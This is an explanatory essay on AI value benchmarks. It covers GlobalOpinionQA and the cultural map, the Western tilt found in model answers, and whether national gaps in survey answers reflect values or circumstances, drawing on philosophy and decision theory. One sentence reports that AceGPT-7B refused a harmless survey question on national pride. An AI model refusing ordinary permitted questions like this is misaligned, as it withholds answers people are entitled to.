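# Do national gaps on AI value benchmarks reflect different values or different circumstances?

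## What gaps between countries do AI value benchmarks find?

A value benchmark asks a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, questions about values or opinions and compares its answers with those of human populations. Most value benchmarks take their questions from international opinion surveys that thousands of people in dozens of countries have already answered. Researchers can then measure national gaps, meaning differences between a model's answers and those of a country's people, or between the answers of people in two countries.

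The best-known result is that models answer most like people in rich Western countries. Two studies that first appeared in 2023 reported this, and researchers have since found much the same with newer models and with models built elsewhere. They know much less about what the national gaps reflect. Russians and Americans may answer a question differently because they care about different things, or because they care about the same things but live under different conditions, hold different beliefs about the world, or attach different meanings to the same act.

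### The surveys, and how a model answers them

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started the World Values Survey in 1981 as an extension of the European Values Study, and it has since covered more than 120 societies, according to *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025). The survey runs in waves, the seventh of which lasted from 2017 to 2022. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, count 66 countries and regions in that wave, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first language. Respondents choose from fixed options, for example by rating how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10, or by picking from a list up to five qualities that children should learn at home.

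The European Values Study asks some of the same questions, and researchers merge the two data sets into the Integrated Values Surveys. The other main source is Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. Its Global Attitudes surveys ask people around the world about politics, media, technology, religion, race and ethnicity.

Researchers can get a model to answer such a question in several ways. They can give it the question with lettered options and read off the probability it assigns to each letter, or they can ask for a single answer many times and count the results. In many recent studies, researchers ask the model to state a percentage for each option, such as 31% for the first and 4% for the second. Liu and colleagues chose this last method because it had matched human answers best in an earlier comparison. The methods measure slightly different things, though, because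 a model that picks a letter is giving something like its own answer, and stating percentages is closer to estimating how some group of people would reply.

A model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt doesn't specify a country or a person. In practice, researchers often tell the model a little, such as that it is an average human being. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study of ten models in eleven languages, found that without such an instruction the models switched between answering as people and answering as machines. For example, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need it.

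### GlobalOpinionQA

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of the two benchmarks, GlobalOpinionQA, which was built at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. The questions include whether men make better business executives than women and whether employers should put citizens ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce. For each question, the researchers calculated the share of each country's respondents who chose each option. Each country is therefore represented by one set of percentages per question, which doesn't show any divisions by age, region or religion within the country.

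To compare a model with a country, Durmus and colleagues take one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of percentages, and average the result over all the questions. The Jensen-Shannon distance is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Call the model's distribution P and the country's Q, and let M be the distribution halfway between them. The distance is then

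D(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ),

where each sum runs over the answer options. With logarithms to base 2 it is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

In an example with invented figures, a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% on a yes-or-no question, while 60% of people in country A and 20% in country B answer yes. For the model and country A, the halfway distribution is 75% yes and 25% no. The first sum is 0.105 and the second is 0.078. Their average is 0.091, and its square root is 0.30, so the similarity is 0.70. The same steps for country B give a distance of 0.63 and a similarity of 0.37. If the similarities on a second question were 0.80 for country A and 0.93 for country B, the averages over both questions would be 0.75 and 0.65, and the model would count as closer to country A.

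The example shows two limits of the measure. The score does not record the direction of a difference, so a model can be equally far from two countries that disagree with it in opposite ways. It also ignores the order of the options, so a model that moves all its weight from "agree strongly" to "agree" loses as much similarity as one that moves it to "disagree strongly". Liu and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which counts a shift to a neighbouring option as smaller than a shift to a remote one.

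Durmus and colleagues tested one model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Its default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers suggest that the training is the likely cause, since most of the text was in English and most of the human feedback came from North Americans, but they did not test this by varying the training data.

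A model ranked as most similar to the United States can still differ greatly from American respondents on particular questions. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave the strong economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of respondents chose it in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. The model was closest to the Americans on this question, but still differed from them by almost 40 percentage points.

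*Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists several 2023 studies in which other researchers asked models the same kind of questions. One collected 1,000 answers per question from GPT-3.5 and compared them with survey data from 65 nations.

### The cultural map

The second benchmark uses an existing map from political science, the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places each country on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much weight people give to religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The other runs from survival values, which center on economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, gender equality, political participation and quality of life.

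*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains how the map is made. The map's makers start with ten survey questions, on topics from happiness to the importance of God. They then use factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many related answers to a few underlying scores, to give each respondent two scores. A country's coordinates are its respondents' average scores.

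Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) put models on this map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The final version, published in 2024, covers five of OpenAI's GPT models. Of the 112 countries and territories in the Integrated Values Surveys, they dropped five that lacked valid answers to at least one of the ten questions. They told each model that it was an average human being responding to a survey. For every model except GPT-3, they repeated the questions with ten variants of that instruction and averaged the positions. They then measured the straight-line distance on the map from each model to each country.

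| Model | Nearest countries (distance) | Farthest countries (distance) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58), Denmark (0.74) | Jordan (5.14), Libya (5.04), Ghana (4.99) | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97), New Zealand (0.98) | Jordan (4.19), Moldova (4.17), Tunisia (4.11) | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28), Iceland (0.31) | Jordan (4.34), Libya (4.22), Tunisia (4.16) | 2.71 |
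| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21), Netherlands (0.45) | Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00), Ghana (3.95) | 2.42 |

GPT-3, the oldest of the five models, had an average distance of 2.39. As a group, the models were closest to English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, and farthest from the countries in the map's African-Islamic group. When Tao and colleagues named a country in the prompt and asked the model to answer as a person from there, the average distance fell for every model.

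All five models' answers leaned towards self-expression by similar amounts, but they varied on the traditional-secular axis. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular than the world average, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the average. The models' answers therefore resembled those of Western countries mainly on tolerance, trust and participation, and much less on religion and authority.

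### Newer models and models from other countries

More recent models still give off-centre answers by default. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3.6-Plus against 40 countries. They drew the map on a smaller scale than Tao and colleagues, so the two studies' numbers are not comparable. When asked only about "a population of adults", the models landed on average between 0.49 and 0.62 units from the countries' real positions. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so always answering at the centre would have been more accurate than any of the four models. Naming the country brought the models much closer, but three of the four then placed countries too far towards self-expression, Qwen3.6-Plus by the most.

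A Western tilt in a Chinese model counts against the simplest explanation for the tilt, which is that American companies train models on American text. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the map study with twelve models of American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese origin. Ten of them answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expression half. The four Chinese models among them had self-expression coordinates between 1.81 and 3.38, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o. AceGPT-7B, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text, could not be placed because it refused the question on national pride.

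A model can fall in the self-expression half without resembling a Western country. On the axis from traditional to secular values, the ten models ranged from −1.72 to 3.96, and two small Qwen models scored so far towards the secular end that they fell outside the published map. Nguyen and Ahmad also warn that changing only the tone of the instructions could move a model by as much as 2.4 units, so a single model's exact coordinates are not very reliable. The finding that all ten lean towards self-expression is more reliable, at least for questions in English, the only language they used.

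Liu and colleagues found a similar result without the map, using 144 opinion questions. They scored how closely a model matched each country from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. Its match with China was not especially close, and its pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's.

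Liu and colleagues also scored each country against the average of all human respondents, a check that most studies leave out. It matters because a model with middling answers will resemble any country whose opinions are close to the world average. Chile was closer to that average than to DeepSeek-R1, so its high rank has more to do with Chile's typical opinions than with the model. The United States was about equally close to both. Some other developed countries were closer to the model, but most countries, especially developing ones such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar, were closer to the human average.

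*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model, and none fitted its home country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst with Chinese respondents. The study gave the models descriptions of people by country, sex, age and education, so it tests how well they imitate people rather than what they answer by default. Qwen3-4B is also a very small model.

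Some studies suggest that a model's origin matters more than this. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, a four-page workshop paper, report that Western models put "Autonomy" first and Chinese models put "Harmony" first. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used statements from debates instead of survey questions, and compared the models with the national scores compiled by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Qwen came close to China's scores on every dimension, but DeepSeek was more like the United States on acceptance of unequal power. A model's origin may well show in some kinds of task, even though it has seldom shown in answers to the World Values Survey.

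### Questions in other languages

When Durmus and colleagues questioned a model in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, its answers stayed closest to those of the United States, Canada and some European countries. *LLMs and Cultural Values* ran a larger test of whether models answer more like a country's people when questioned in their language. It used ten models, including two Chinese ones and a French one, and first-language speakers checked the translations. For 23 questions from the World Values Survey, the study correlated the models' average answers in each language with the average answers of people in eleven countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's answers rise and fall from question to question exactly as the country's do.

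| Language of the prompt | Correlation with people in the matching country | Correlation with people in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic (Egypt) | .26 | .69 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | .36 | .75 |
| Chinese (China) | .38 | .81 |
| Hindi (India) | .25 | .67 |
| Farsi (Iran) | .30 | .67 |
| Russian (Russia) | .23 | .76 |
| Turkish (Turkey) | .28 | .67 |
| Japanese (Japan) | .74 | .78 |
| Dutch (Netherlands) | .84 | .83 |
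| English (United States) | .82 | .81 |

Whatever the prompt language, the answers were closest to those of respondents in Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Because that group includes Japan, "Western" may not be an accurate label for it. The prompt language did have some effect. Answers to Turkish prompts correlated at .28 with those of Turkish respondents, compared with an average of .17 across all eleven prompt languages. But answers to Russian prompts matched Russian respondents slightly less well than the average across languages.

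Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about language. In over 82% of their 240 comparisons, a prompt in the country's own language brought the model closer to that country. The gains were modest. Averaged over eight models, the match with China rose from 0.812 with English prompts to 0.837 with Chinese prompts. The two studies are compatible because a change of language can bring a model a little closer to a country and still leave it closer to several others.

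Greater fluency in a language does not reliably help a model match local opinion either. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched local opinion better, but among OpenAI's models this held only in English.

### From survey answers to advice

Gaps also appear when chatbots give advice, which is closer to ordinary use than answering a questionnaire. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a career that one's parents oppose, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and the paper compared these scores with local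 answers to the World Values Survey. The advice was more individualist than the survey answers by 0.76 points on average, and by 1.85 points for Nigeria. For Japan, it was less individualist by 0.43 points. Prompts in the user's own language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist.

The direction of this result fits the survey studies, but its size depends on some debatable choices. The study compares the advice given for each dilemma with answers to a single survey question. For example, it compares advice about an arranged marriage with a country's attitude to divorce. It also assumes that a 3 from the scoring models means the same as the middle of a survey scale.

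### What the distances leave open

These studies measure how far apart two sets of answers are, but not the reasons for the answers. On the question about democracy and the economy, 83% of Russian respondents chose the strong economy, compared with 41% of American respondents. Russians may care less about democracy for its own sake. Or they may care about it just as much but have less money, have seen elected governments preside over hard times, or doubt that the democracy on offer would be a good one. Any of these explanations would produce the same percentages and the same similarity score. Someone who wanted a model to serve Russians well would need to know whether the gap reflects different values or different circumstances, because a model can take in facts about incomes and institutions, but a difference in what people ultimately care about would remain even after it had all the facts.

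## What would make a gap one of values, and what would make it one of circumstances?

Two people can care about the same things, to the same degree, and still give opposite answers to a survey question. The World Values Survey's list of qualities that children should learn at home includes obedience and independence. A parent who wants her child to do well in life might pick obedience where employers reward it and independence where they don't, which is a difference in conditions. She might pick obedience because she wrongly thinks employers reward it, which is a difference in factual beliefs. Or she might live where children show respect by not answering back, so "obedience" means something different to her than to a parent elsewhere, which is a difference in conventions.

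Conditions, beliefs and conventions are all circumstances, and someone who knows them can state them as information. A fundamental value is something a person cares about for its own sake and would still care about after learning every relevant fact. For example, a parent holds obedience as a fundamental value if she would want an obedient child even if obedience brought the child no advantage. A national gap is one of circumstances to the extent that it would disappear if people in both countries answered for the same conditions, with the same beliefs and conventions. Any part that would remain is a gap in values.

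### The democracy question, worked through

When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 83% of respondents in Russia chose the economy, but fewer than half did in Turkey and the United States. A small example with invented numbers shows how people in two countries could answer this question differently even if they had the same values.

Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, a formula that gives a higher number to situations the person prefers. Suppose that everyone in both countries has the same one:

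U = ln(income) + ln(freedom).

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit of income or freedom adds less utility than the one before. If the first country has an income of 2 and a freedom of 6, one more unit of income adds ln(3) − ln(2) = 0.41 to utility, and one more unit of freedom adds ln(7) − ln(6) = 0.15. People there would rather have the income. If the second country has an income of 10 and a freedom of 5, one more unit of income adds 0.10 and one more unit of freedom adds 0.18, so people there would rather have the freedom.

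The same pair of answers can come from countries with the same conditions but different values. For example, both countries could have an income of 5 and a freedom of 5, while people in the first give income three times the weight of freedom and people in the second give freedom twice the weight of income.

| | Income, freedom | Weight on income, on freedom | Gain from one more unit of income | Gain from one more unit of freedom | Choice |
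|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same values, first country | 2, 6 | 1, 1 | 0.41 | 0.15 | Economy |
| Same values, second country | 10, 5 | 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | Democracy |
| Same conditions, first country | 5, 5 | 3, 1 | 0.55 | 0.18 | Economy |
| Same conditions, second country | 5, 5 | 1, 2 | 0.18 | 0.36 | Democracy |

Beliefs are a third factor that can change people's answers. Suppose people in the second country, with income at 10 and freedom at 5, doubt that a "good democracy" would bring them the extra freedom. If they think the chance is below about 52%, their expected gain from democracy falls below the 0.10 they would gain from the economy. They then choose the economy too, even though their income, their freedom and what they care about haven't changed.

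The example uses made-up values, such as a Russian income of 2 and an American freedom of 5, so it shows only what is possible and doesn't explain the real figures. The result also depends on comparing fixed steps. With this formula, a 10% rise in income is worth as much as a 10% rise in freedom in every country, and respondents weren't told how large an improvement in either to imagine. The actual percentages would also be hard to explain by income alone. Turkey and Russia have long been much closer to each other in average income than either is to the United States, yet the Turkish answers are close to the American ones and far from the Russian.

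Values and conditions can also interact, so a gap can't always be divided into a part due to values and a part due to conditions. If both countries in the last two rows were very poor and very free, at 1 and 20, both would choose the economy despite their different weights, and the survey would show no gap. Equal answers are therefore weak evidence of equal values. Durmus and colleagues mention that about 31% of both Americans and Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The two groups may have the same reasons, or different reasons that produce the same percentage.

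The model gave the strong economy a probability of 1.35%. Its own conditions can't explain that answer, as a country's might, because a model has no income and lives under no government. The prompt gave no conditions either, so the answer could reflect an assumption about whose economy is at stake as easily as a fixed preference for democracy. The figure is also a poor guide to how strong such a preference would be, because models trained on human feedback, as Durmus and colleagues note, tend to spread their probability over the options less evenly than models without that training.

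### When a disagreement is fundamental

Philosophers call a moral disagreement fundamental if it would survive even if both sides shared all the relevant non-moral facts and reasoned without error, which is a stricter standard than a gap between percentages. Gilbert Harman, a philosopher who defended several forms of moral relativism, set out much the same conditions in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978). Neither side's judgment may rest on a mistake about the facts, a failure to appreciate them fully, or bad reasoning.

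Harman also requires the two judgments to be about the same particular case, and survey answers often don't meet this condition. A Russian who chooses the strong economy is probably thinking of Russia, and an American who chooses democracy is probably thinking of the United States. To find out whether they disagree, a researcher would have to ask each of them about both countries. They might both say that Russia needs a stronger economy and that the United States needs a better democracy. In that case they agree, and their original answers differed only because they were about different countries.

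No two people have ever shared all the relevant facts, so researchers can only approximate the test. They can look for groups that hold the same beliefs about an act but judge it differently, as the philosopher Richard Brandt did among the Hopi, or they can give both sides the same information and see whether their answers converge. If the answers still differ, that is not conclusive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), defenders of objective morality blame many lasting disagreements on passion, prejudice, ideology or self-interest, which can distort even a well-informed person's judgment. The entry also notes that it is hard to establish empirically that self-interest is the source of a disagreement.

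The burden of proof falls on both sides. Someone who attributes a gap to circumstances has to do more than name one that would explain it, which is easy. As the encyclopedia entry points out, someone who denies that a disagreement is really moral has to show that the circumstance is the best explanation. Someone who attributes a gap to values has just as much to show, because there may be a circumstance that nobody has found yet.

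Countries can also differ in fundamental values without disagreeing about morality. If people in one country care more about leisure than people in another do, neither group has to think the other is mistaken. The idea of a fundamental disagreement therefore suits questions about abortion or divorce better than questions about what matters in one's own life.

### The same principles with different results

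Some moral differences between countries are differences in what people ought to do, and these may not come from different basic principles. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon called one such view parametric universalism. It holds that the same basic moral principles apply everywhere but require different acts under different local conditions, as a formula gives different results for different inputs. One of his examples in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is a driver whose car has broken down. Driving past is seriously wrong where a night outdoors could kill the stranded driver, but much less serious in a safe place with mild weather.

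Scanlon's general theory, contractualism, explains how one test can give both results. On this theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes the test, a person can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening him if every alternative would burden someone else more. In a freezing climate, a principle that lets people drive past could leave the stranded driver to die, while a duty to stop would delay other drivers by an hour, so she can reasonably reject the principle. In a mild climate, the same principle might leave her with an uncomfortable evening, which makes her objection much weaker, so the duty changes with the climate although the test stays the same.

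Conventions can change a duty as well. In Harman's example, people in England ought to drive on the left and people in France on the right, though both follow the principle that one should drive on the side that law and custom prescribe. The philosopher Shelly Kagan similarly says in *Relativism* that societies may show respect in different ways and still share the requirement to show it. Scanlon allows for such cases too. Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, points to a passage in which Scanlon says that people should keep to the established local practice when several principles could acceptably govern an activity. Rules about privacy seem to fit this description. But Adams thinks that Scanlon regarded such cases as fairly peripheral to morality. Established practice can more easily explain why politeness differs between Japan and Brazil than why countries differ on abortion, where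 few people on either side would accept that the other rule is just as good.

Relativism about moral truth, by contrast, holds that a moral judgment is true or false only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. Suppose that polygamy is wrong in one society and permissible in another. A parametric universalist would expect some difference in conditions or conventions to explain this, and would expect a well-informed person from anywhere to agree about both societies. A relativist thinks that the two societies' moral codes can be the whole explanation. In Harman's version, two people can be under different moral demands even if no more basic demand applies to both of them and, together with their situations, explains the difference.

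Relativists themselves insist on this distinction. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, David Velleman imagines that the Mbuti build lean-tos for shelter and the Kikuyu build huts. He argues that it would not be relativism to say that "needing shelter and being a Kikuyu" is a reason to build a hut, because an Mbuti could accept that too. The reason would hold for everybody and just mention a circumstance. A relativist has to say that the same complete set of facts is a reason to do one thing in one community and something else in the other.

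Harman discusses an objection that would eliminate the distinction between values and circumstances. If one person has a duty that another lacks, something must explain it. Perhaps the first accepts a principle that the second doesn't. But both may be subject to a more basic demand to act on the principles they accept, in which case they differ only in their situations. Anyone could use this argument to turn every difference in values into one of circumstances, which is why a person's fundamental values can't count as part of her circumstances. A language model could use the information that "people here care more about order than about freedom", but it still describes a difference in values.

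Survey data are evidence about whether the judgments people make in different countries could come from the same principles applied to different conditions and beliefs. They can't show whether relativism about moral truth is correct, because one side could be wrong if Russians and Americans disagreed fundamentally, and both could be wrong if they agreed about everything.

### Why answers alone can't separate beliefs from values

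A researcher can look up a country's average income, but not what its people expect from their next government. Suppose two respondents both think that a democracy is worth having only if the elected government is honest, and both value a strong economy at 4 units. The first thinks there is a 20% chance of an honest government and would value a democracy with one at 10 units, so democracy is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to him. The second thinks the chance is 80% but would value an honest democracy at only 2.5 units, so democracy is worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 to her. Both choose the strong economy, but he does so because he expects corruption, while she does so because she doesn't care much about democracy.

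A bet may not reveal their beliefs either. Suppose the researcher asks how much each of them would pay for a ticket that wins $100 if the next government is honest. He should offer less than she does, but that could be because he thinks an honest government is unlikely, or because he expects $100 to be worth less to him under one, when he would no longer need money for bribes. The economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a 1971 letter to the statistician Leonard Savage. A man whose wife faces a dangerous operation may prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on a coin toss, even if he thinks the chances are equal, because money would mean little to him without her.

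Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world turns out to be the real one. Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni are among those who studied what choices can reveal when utility is state-dependent, and the basic result is negative. Suppose that a person gives each state s the probability p(s), gives outcome x in that state the utility u(x, s), and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Now take any other probabilities q(s), none of them zero, and define a second utility function as

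v(x, s) = p(s) u(x, s) / q(s).

An option f gives the outcome f(s) in state s. Its expected utility for someone with the beliefs q and the values v is

Σ q(s) v(f(s), s) = Σ q(s) · p(s) u(f(s), s) / q(s) = Σ p(s) u(f(s), s),

because q(s) cancels. Every option therefore gets the same score from the two people, and they will make the same choices however many options a researcher offers them. The two respondents above fit the formula, since 10 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.5.

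Savage avoided the problem by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state. That assumption yields a single set of probabilities, but people's choices don't prove it, and it is doubtful for money and even more doubtful for democracy. Drèze and Karni looked for other kinds of evidence. Drèze considered people who can influence which state comes about, because their effort is some evidence of how much they want it. Karni, with David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, considered what people would choose if they were given the probabilities.

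That second idea carries over easily to surveys. If the researcher asks the two respondents to suppose that the elected government is certain to be honest, the first switches to democracy, because 10 is more than 4, and the second stays with the economy, because 2.5 is less than 4. Surveys can also ask directly how honest people expect their government to be. Stated beliefs are imperfect evidence, since someone who dislikes democracy for other reasons may be quick to call elected politicians corrupt. The result means that the answers to one question about priorities, or to many questions of the same kind, are not enough to tell beliefs from values, though other evidence may be.

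### Assuming that everyone wants the same things

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should assume tastes are stable over time and similar among people, and should explain differences in behaviour by differences in incomes and prices, where "prices" include time and effort. Their argument is mainly about method. An explanation from tastes is too easy, because "Russians simply care more about the economy" would fit any percentage and predicts nothing else. An explanation from income makes further predictions, for example that rich Russians should answer more like Americans, and that the answers should change after a boom or a recession.

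Stigler and Becker explained why some people love music and others don't by arguing that everyone wants musical enjoyment, which they produce from recordings, time and their own skill at listening. Someone who has listened a great deal has more of this skill and gets more enjoyment out of each hour, so she listens more. She appears to have acquired a stronger taste for music, but on their account she has become better at producing the same enjoyment that everyone wants. One could similarly argue that elections are worth more to people who grew up with free ones, because they know how to get something out of them by organising, complaining or voting a bad mayor out.

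The main objection is that nobody can observe this skill directly. If the only evidence that a person has a lot of it is that she listens to a lot of music, then "more skill" is just another name for "more taste", and the explanation is as easy as the one Stigler and Becker wanted to avoid. The assumption of common tastes is useful when researchers can measure prices, incomes or skills separately, because then its predictions can fail. But if a gap remains after they have accounted for every circumstance they can measure, the assumption implies that they missed one, so no data could show that people in two countries want different things. The assumption is a sensible enough rule for deciding what to check first, but it would need separate evidence as a claim about what people in different countries care about.

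### Words and perceptions that mix the two

Words such as courage, treachery and honour describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call the ideas behind them thick concepts, a term that became widespread after Williams (1985), *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. A man who says that he must answer an insult because his honour is at stake is partly reporting local circumstances, which an outsider could learn. Convention determines which remarks count as insults, and a man who lets one pass may find that nobody will do business with him or marry into his family. He cares about honour for its own sake if he would still feel bound to answer the same remark in a city where ignoring it had no such consequences. If he would happily ignore it there, his honour was mainly a means to other things.

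Values and circumstances are not always so easy to separate. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that not just anything can count as rude or courageous, so people who use these words must share some standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for this argument. If courage means facing difficulty for the sake of something good, nearly everyone values it, but a warrior and a pacifist will apply the word to very different acts. If it means risking death in battle, they will agree about which acts are courageous, but the pacifist won't value them. Whether a survey finds agreement about courage could therefore depend on how it defines the word. The phrase "a good democracy" has the same problem, because people with different values may apply it to different governments.

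Some philosophers go further and hold that nobody could work out which acts a thick word covers without some grasp of why its users care about those acts. Bernard Williams accepted this but thought a sympathetic observer could learn to use a community's concept as its members do, without adopting their values. If Williams is right, an outsider can learn to predict what people will call honourable, but would need much more than a list of facts about their laws and incomes.

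The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that translation limits how far such differences can go. If another people seemed to be wrong about trees again and again, we would start to suspect that we had mistranslated their word for "tree". Davidson thought that this applied to moral words too, so that extensive moral disagreement is impossible. But moral words may be more like "amusing" than like "tree", and we can readily believe that other people laugh at different things. Davidson's argument still gives a reason to check the translation when two countries' answers to a question are implausibly far apart.

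Values can also affect what people come to believe. Someone who cares a great deal about public order will notice that burglaries rose after an election, and someone who cares about free speech will notice that a newspaper reopened. After a few years the two may have quite different beliefs about what elections do, even though they live in the same town and could have read the same reports. If they agreed once both had learned all the facts, their disagreement was not fundamental, and its immediate cause was their different beliefs. But those beliefs came from a difference in values, which would probably lead to new differences in belief after the next election, so giving people information once might close such a gap only for a while.

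### What caused a value, and what it depends on now

A value can begin as a response to conditions and outlast them. A woman who grew up during a famine might learn never to throw food away. Sixty years later, living in a rich city, she might still tell a survey interviewer that thrift is among the most important things a child can learn. Hunger caused her attitude, but we can't infer from that what sustains it today. She may fear that the shortages will come back, which is a belief. Her neighbours may look down on people who waste food, which is a local convention. Or she may have come to hate waste itself, in which case thrift is now one of her fundamental values.

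Her answer is the same in all three cases, but what would change it differs. In the first, good evidence that the food supply is secure would change it; in the second, a move to a place where nobody minds waste would; in the third, neither would. Her attitude can be a fundamental value even though a circumstance produced it. Everything people care about has some cause in their upbringing, surroundings or biology, so if having such a cause ruled an attitude out, nobody would have any fundamental values.

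Suppose that people in poorer countries choose the strong economy more often. They may be responding to their present income, and would answer differently if they became richer. Or earlier poverty may have shaped what they care about, and they would give the same answer for the rest of their lives. Even then, the country's average could change as people who grew up in better times replaced them. A comparison of countries in a single year can't tell these possibilities apart, because countries that are poor now were mostly poor a generation ago.

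Many Russians lived through the 1990s, when elections coincided with a collapse in incomes. Some of those who now choose the strong economy may expect an elected government to bring the same hardship, and ten years of prosperity under one might persuade them otherwise. Others may have come out of that decade caring more about security than about having a say in government, and ten good years would make no difference to them.

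## Which benchmark questions ask about values, and which about facts, experience or behaviour?

Value benchmarks combine several kinds of survey answers into a single distance, although only some kinds could reveal a fundamental value even in principle. A woman who says she has signed a petition is reporting her behaviour. If she says that most people can be trusted, she is describing how she sees other people. If she says that abortion is never justifiable, she is making a moral judgment, which may rest on further beliefs.

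### The ten questions behind the cultural map

Tao and colleagues list the wording of all ten questions they put to the models. The happiness question, answered on a scale from 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy), asks about experience. People in a country at war may be less happy than others but want happiness just as much. Convention also affects the answers, because equally contented people will answer more modestly where it sounds boastful to call oneself very happy. A person's values affect the answer only indirectly, through what makes her happy.

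The trust question asks people to choose between saying that most people can be trusted and saying that you need to be very careful in dealing with people, though both can be true. Suppose two market traders each think that 90% of strangers are honest, and each can earn 10 by letting a stranger pay next week. The expected gain is 0.9 × 10 = 9. For a trader with savings, an unpaid bill does damage worth 50, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5 and she gives credit. For a trader without savings, the damage is 100, so the expected loss is 10 and he refuses. They hold the same belief about strangers but may well answer the trust question differently. The answer depends mostly on how honest other people seem and how much harm misplaced trust would do, though some people also regard trusting others as a duty.

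Respondents also say whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be a good thing, a bad thing, or something they don't mind. The word "greater" makes the answer depend on how much respect there is now. If two people both want a level of 6 out of 10, the one whose country is at 3 will welcome an increase and the one whose country is at 8 will not. The answer also depends on which authorities they have in mind, since a person can want more respect for honest judges and less for police who take bribes.

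The petition question records whether someone has signed a petition, might sign one, or never would. Where people can lose their jobs or their freedom for signing, even those who care deeply about politics may never have signed one. Others have had no occasion to sign, or they doubt that petitions achieve much. Only the answer "never" could reflect a value, such as a belief that citizens shouldn't press their rulers, but people who are afraid to sign would give the same answer.

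How important God is in a respondent's life depends first on a metaphysical belief, whether there is a God at all.

The benchmark questions come closest to asking for a moral judgment when they ask how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are, but the answers still depend on factual beliefs. Someone may condemn homosexuality because he thinks that people choose it or that it harms children, and might judge it differently if he gave up those beliefs. Respondents may also differ on whether "homosexuality" means an orientation or particular acts.

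The abortion question doesn't say why the woman wants an abortion, so one respondent may imagine a pregnancy that threatens her life and another a pregnancy that comes at a bad time. Many answers also depend on whether the respondent considers the foetus a person, and it is hard to say whether that is a belief or a value. If it is a belief about what the foetus is, agreement on it would remove much of the dispute. But calling the foetus a person may already imply that it has a right to life, which would make it a value judgement.

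National pride depends on what a country has done and on what its people know about it. Citizens of a country that has just fought a shameful war could be as attached to their country as Norwegians are to Norway, but much less proud of it. In some places people also avoid the word "proud" because they associate it with extremists.

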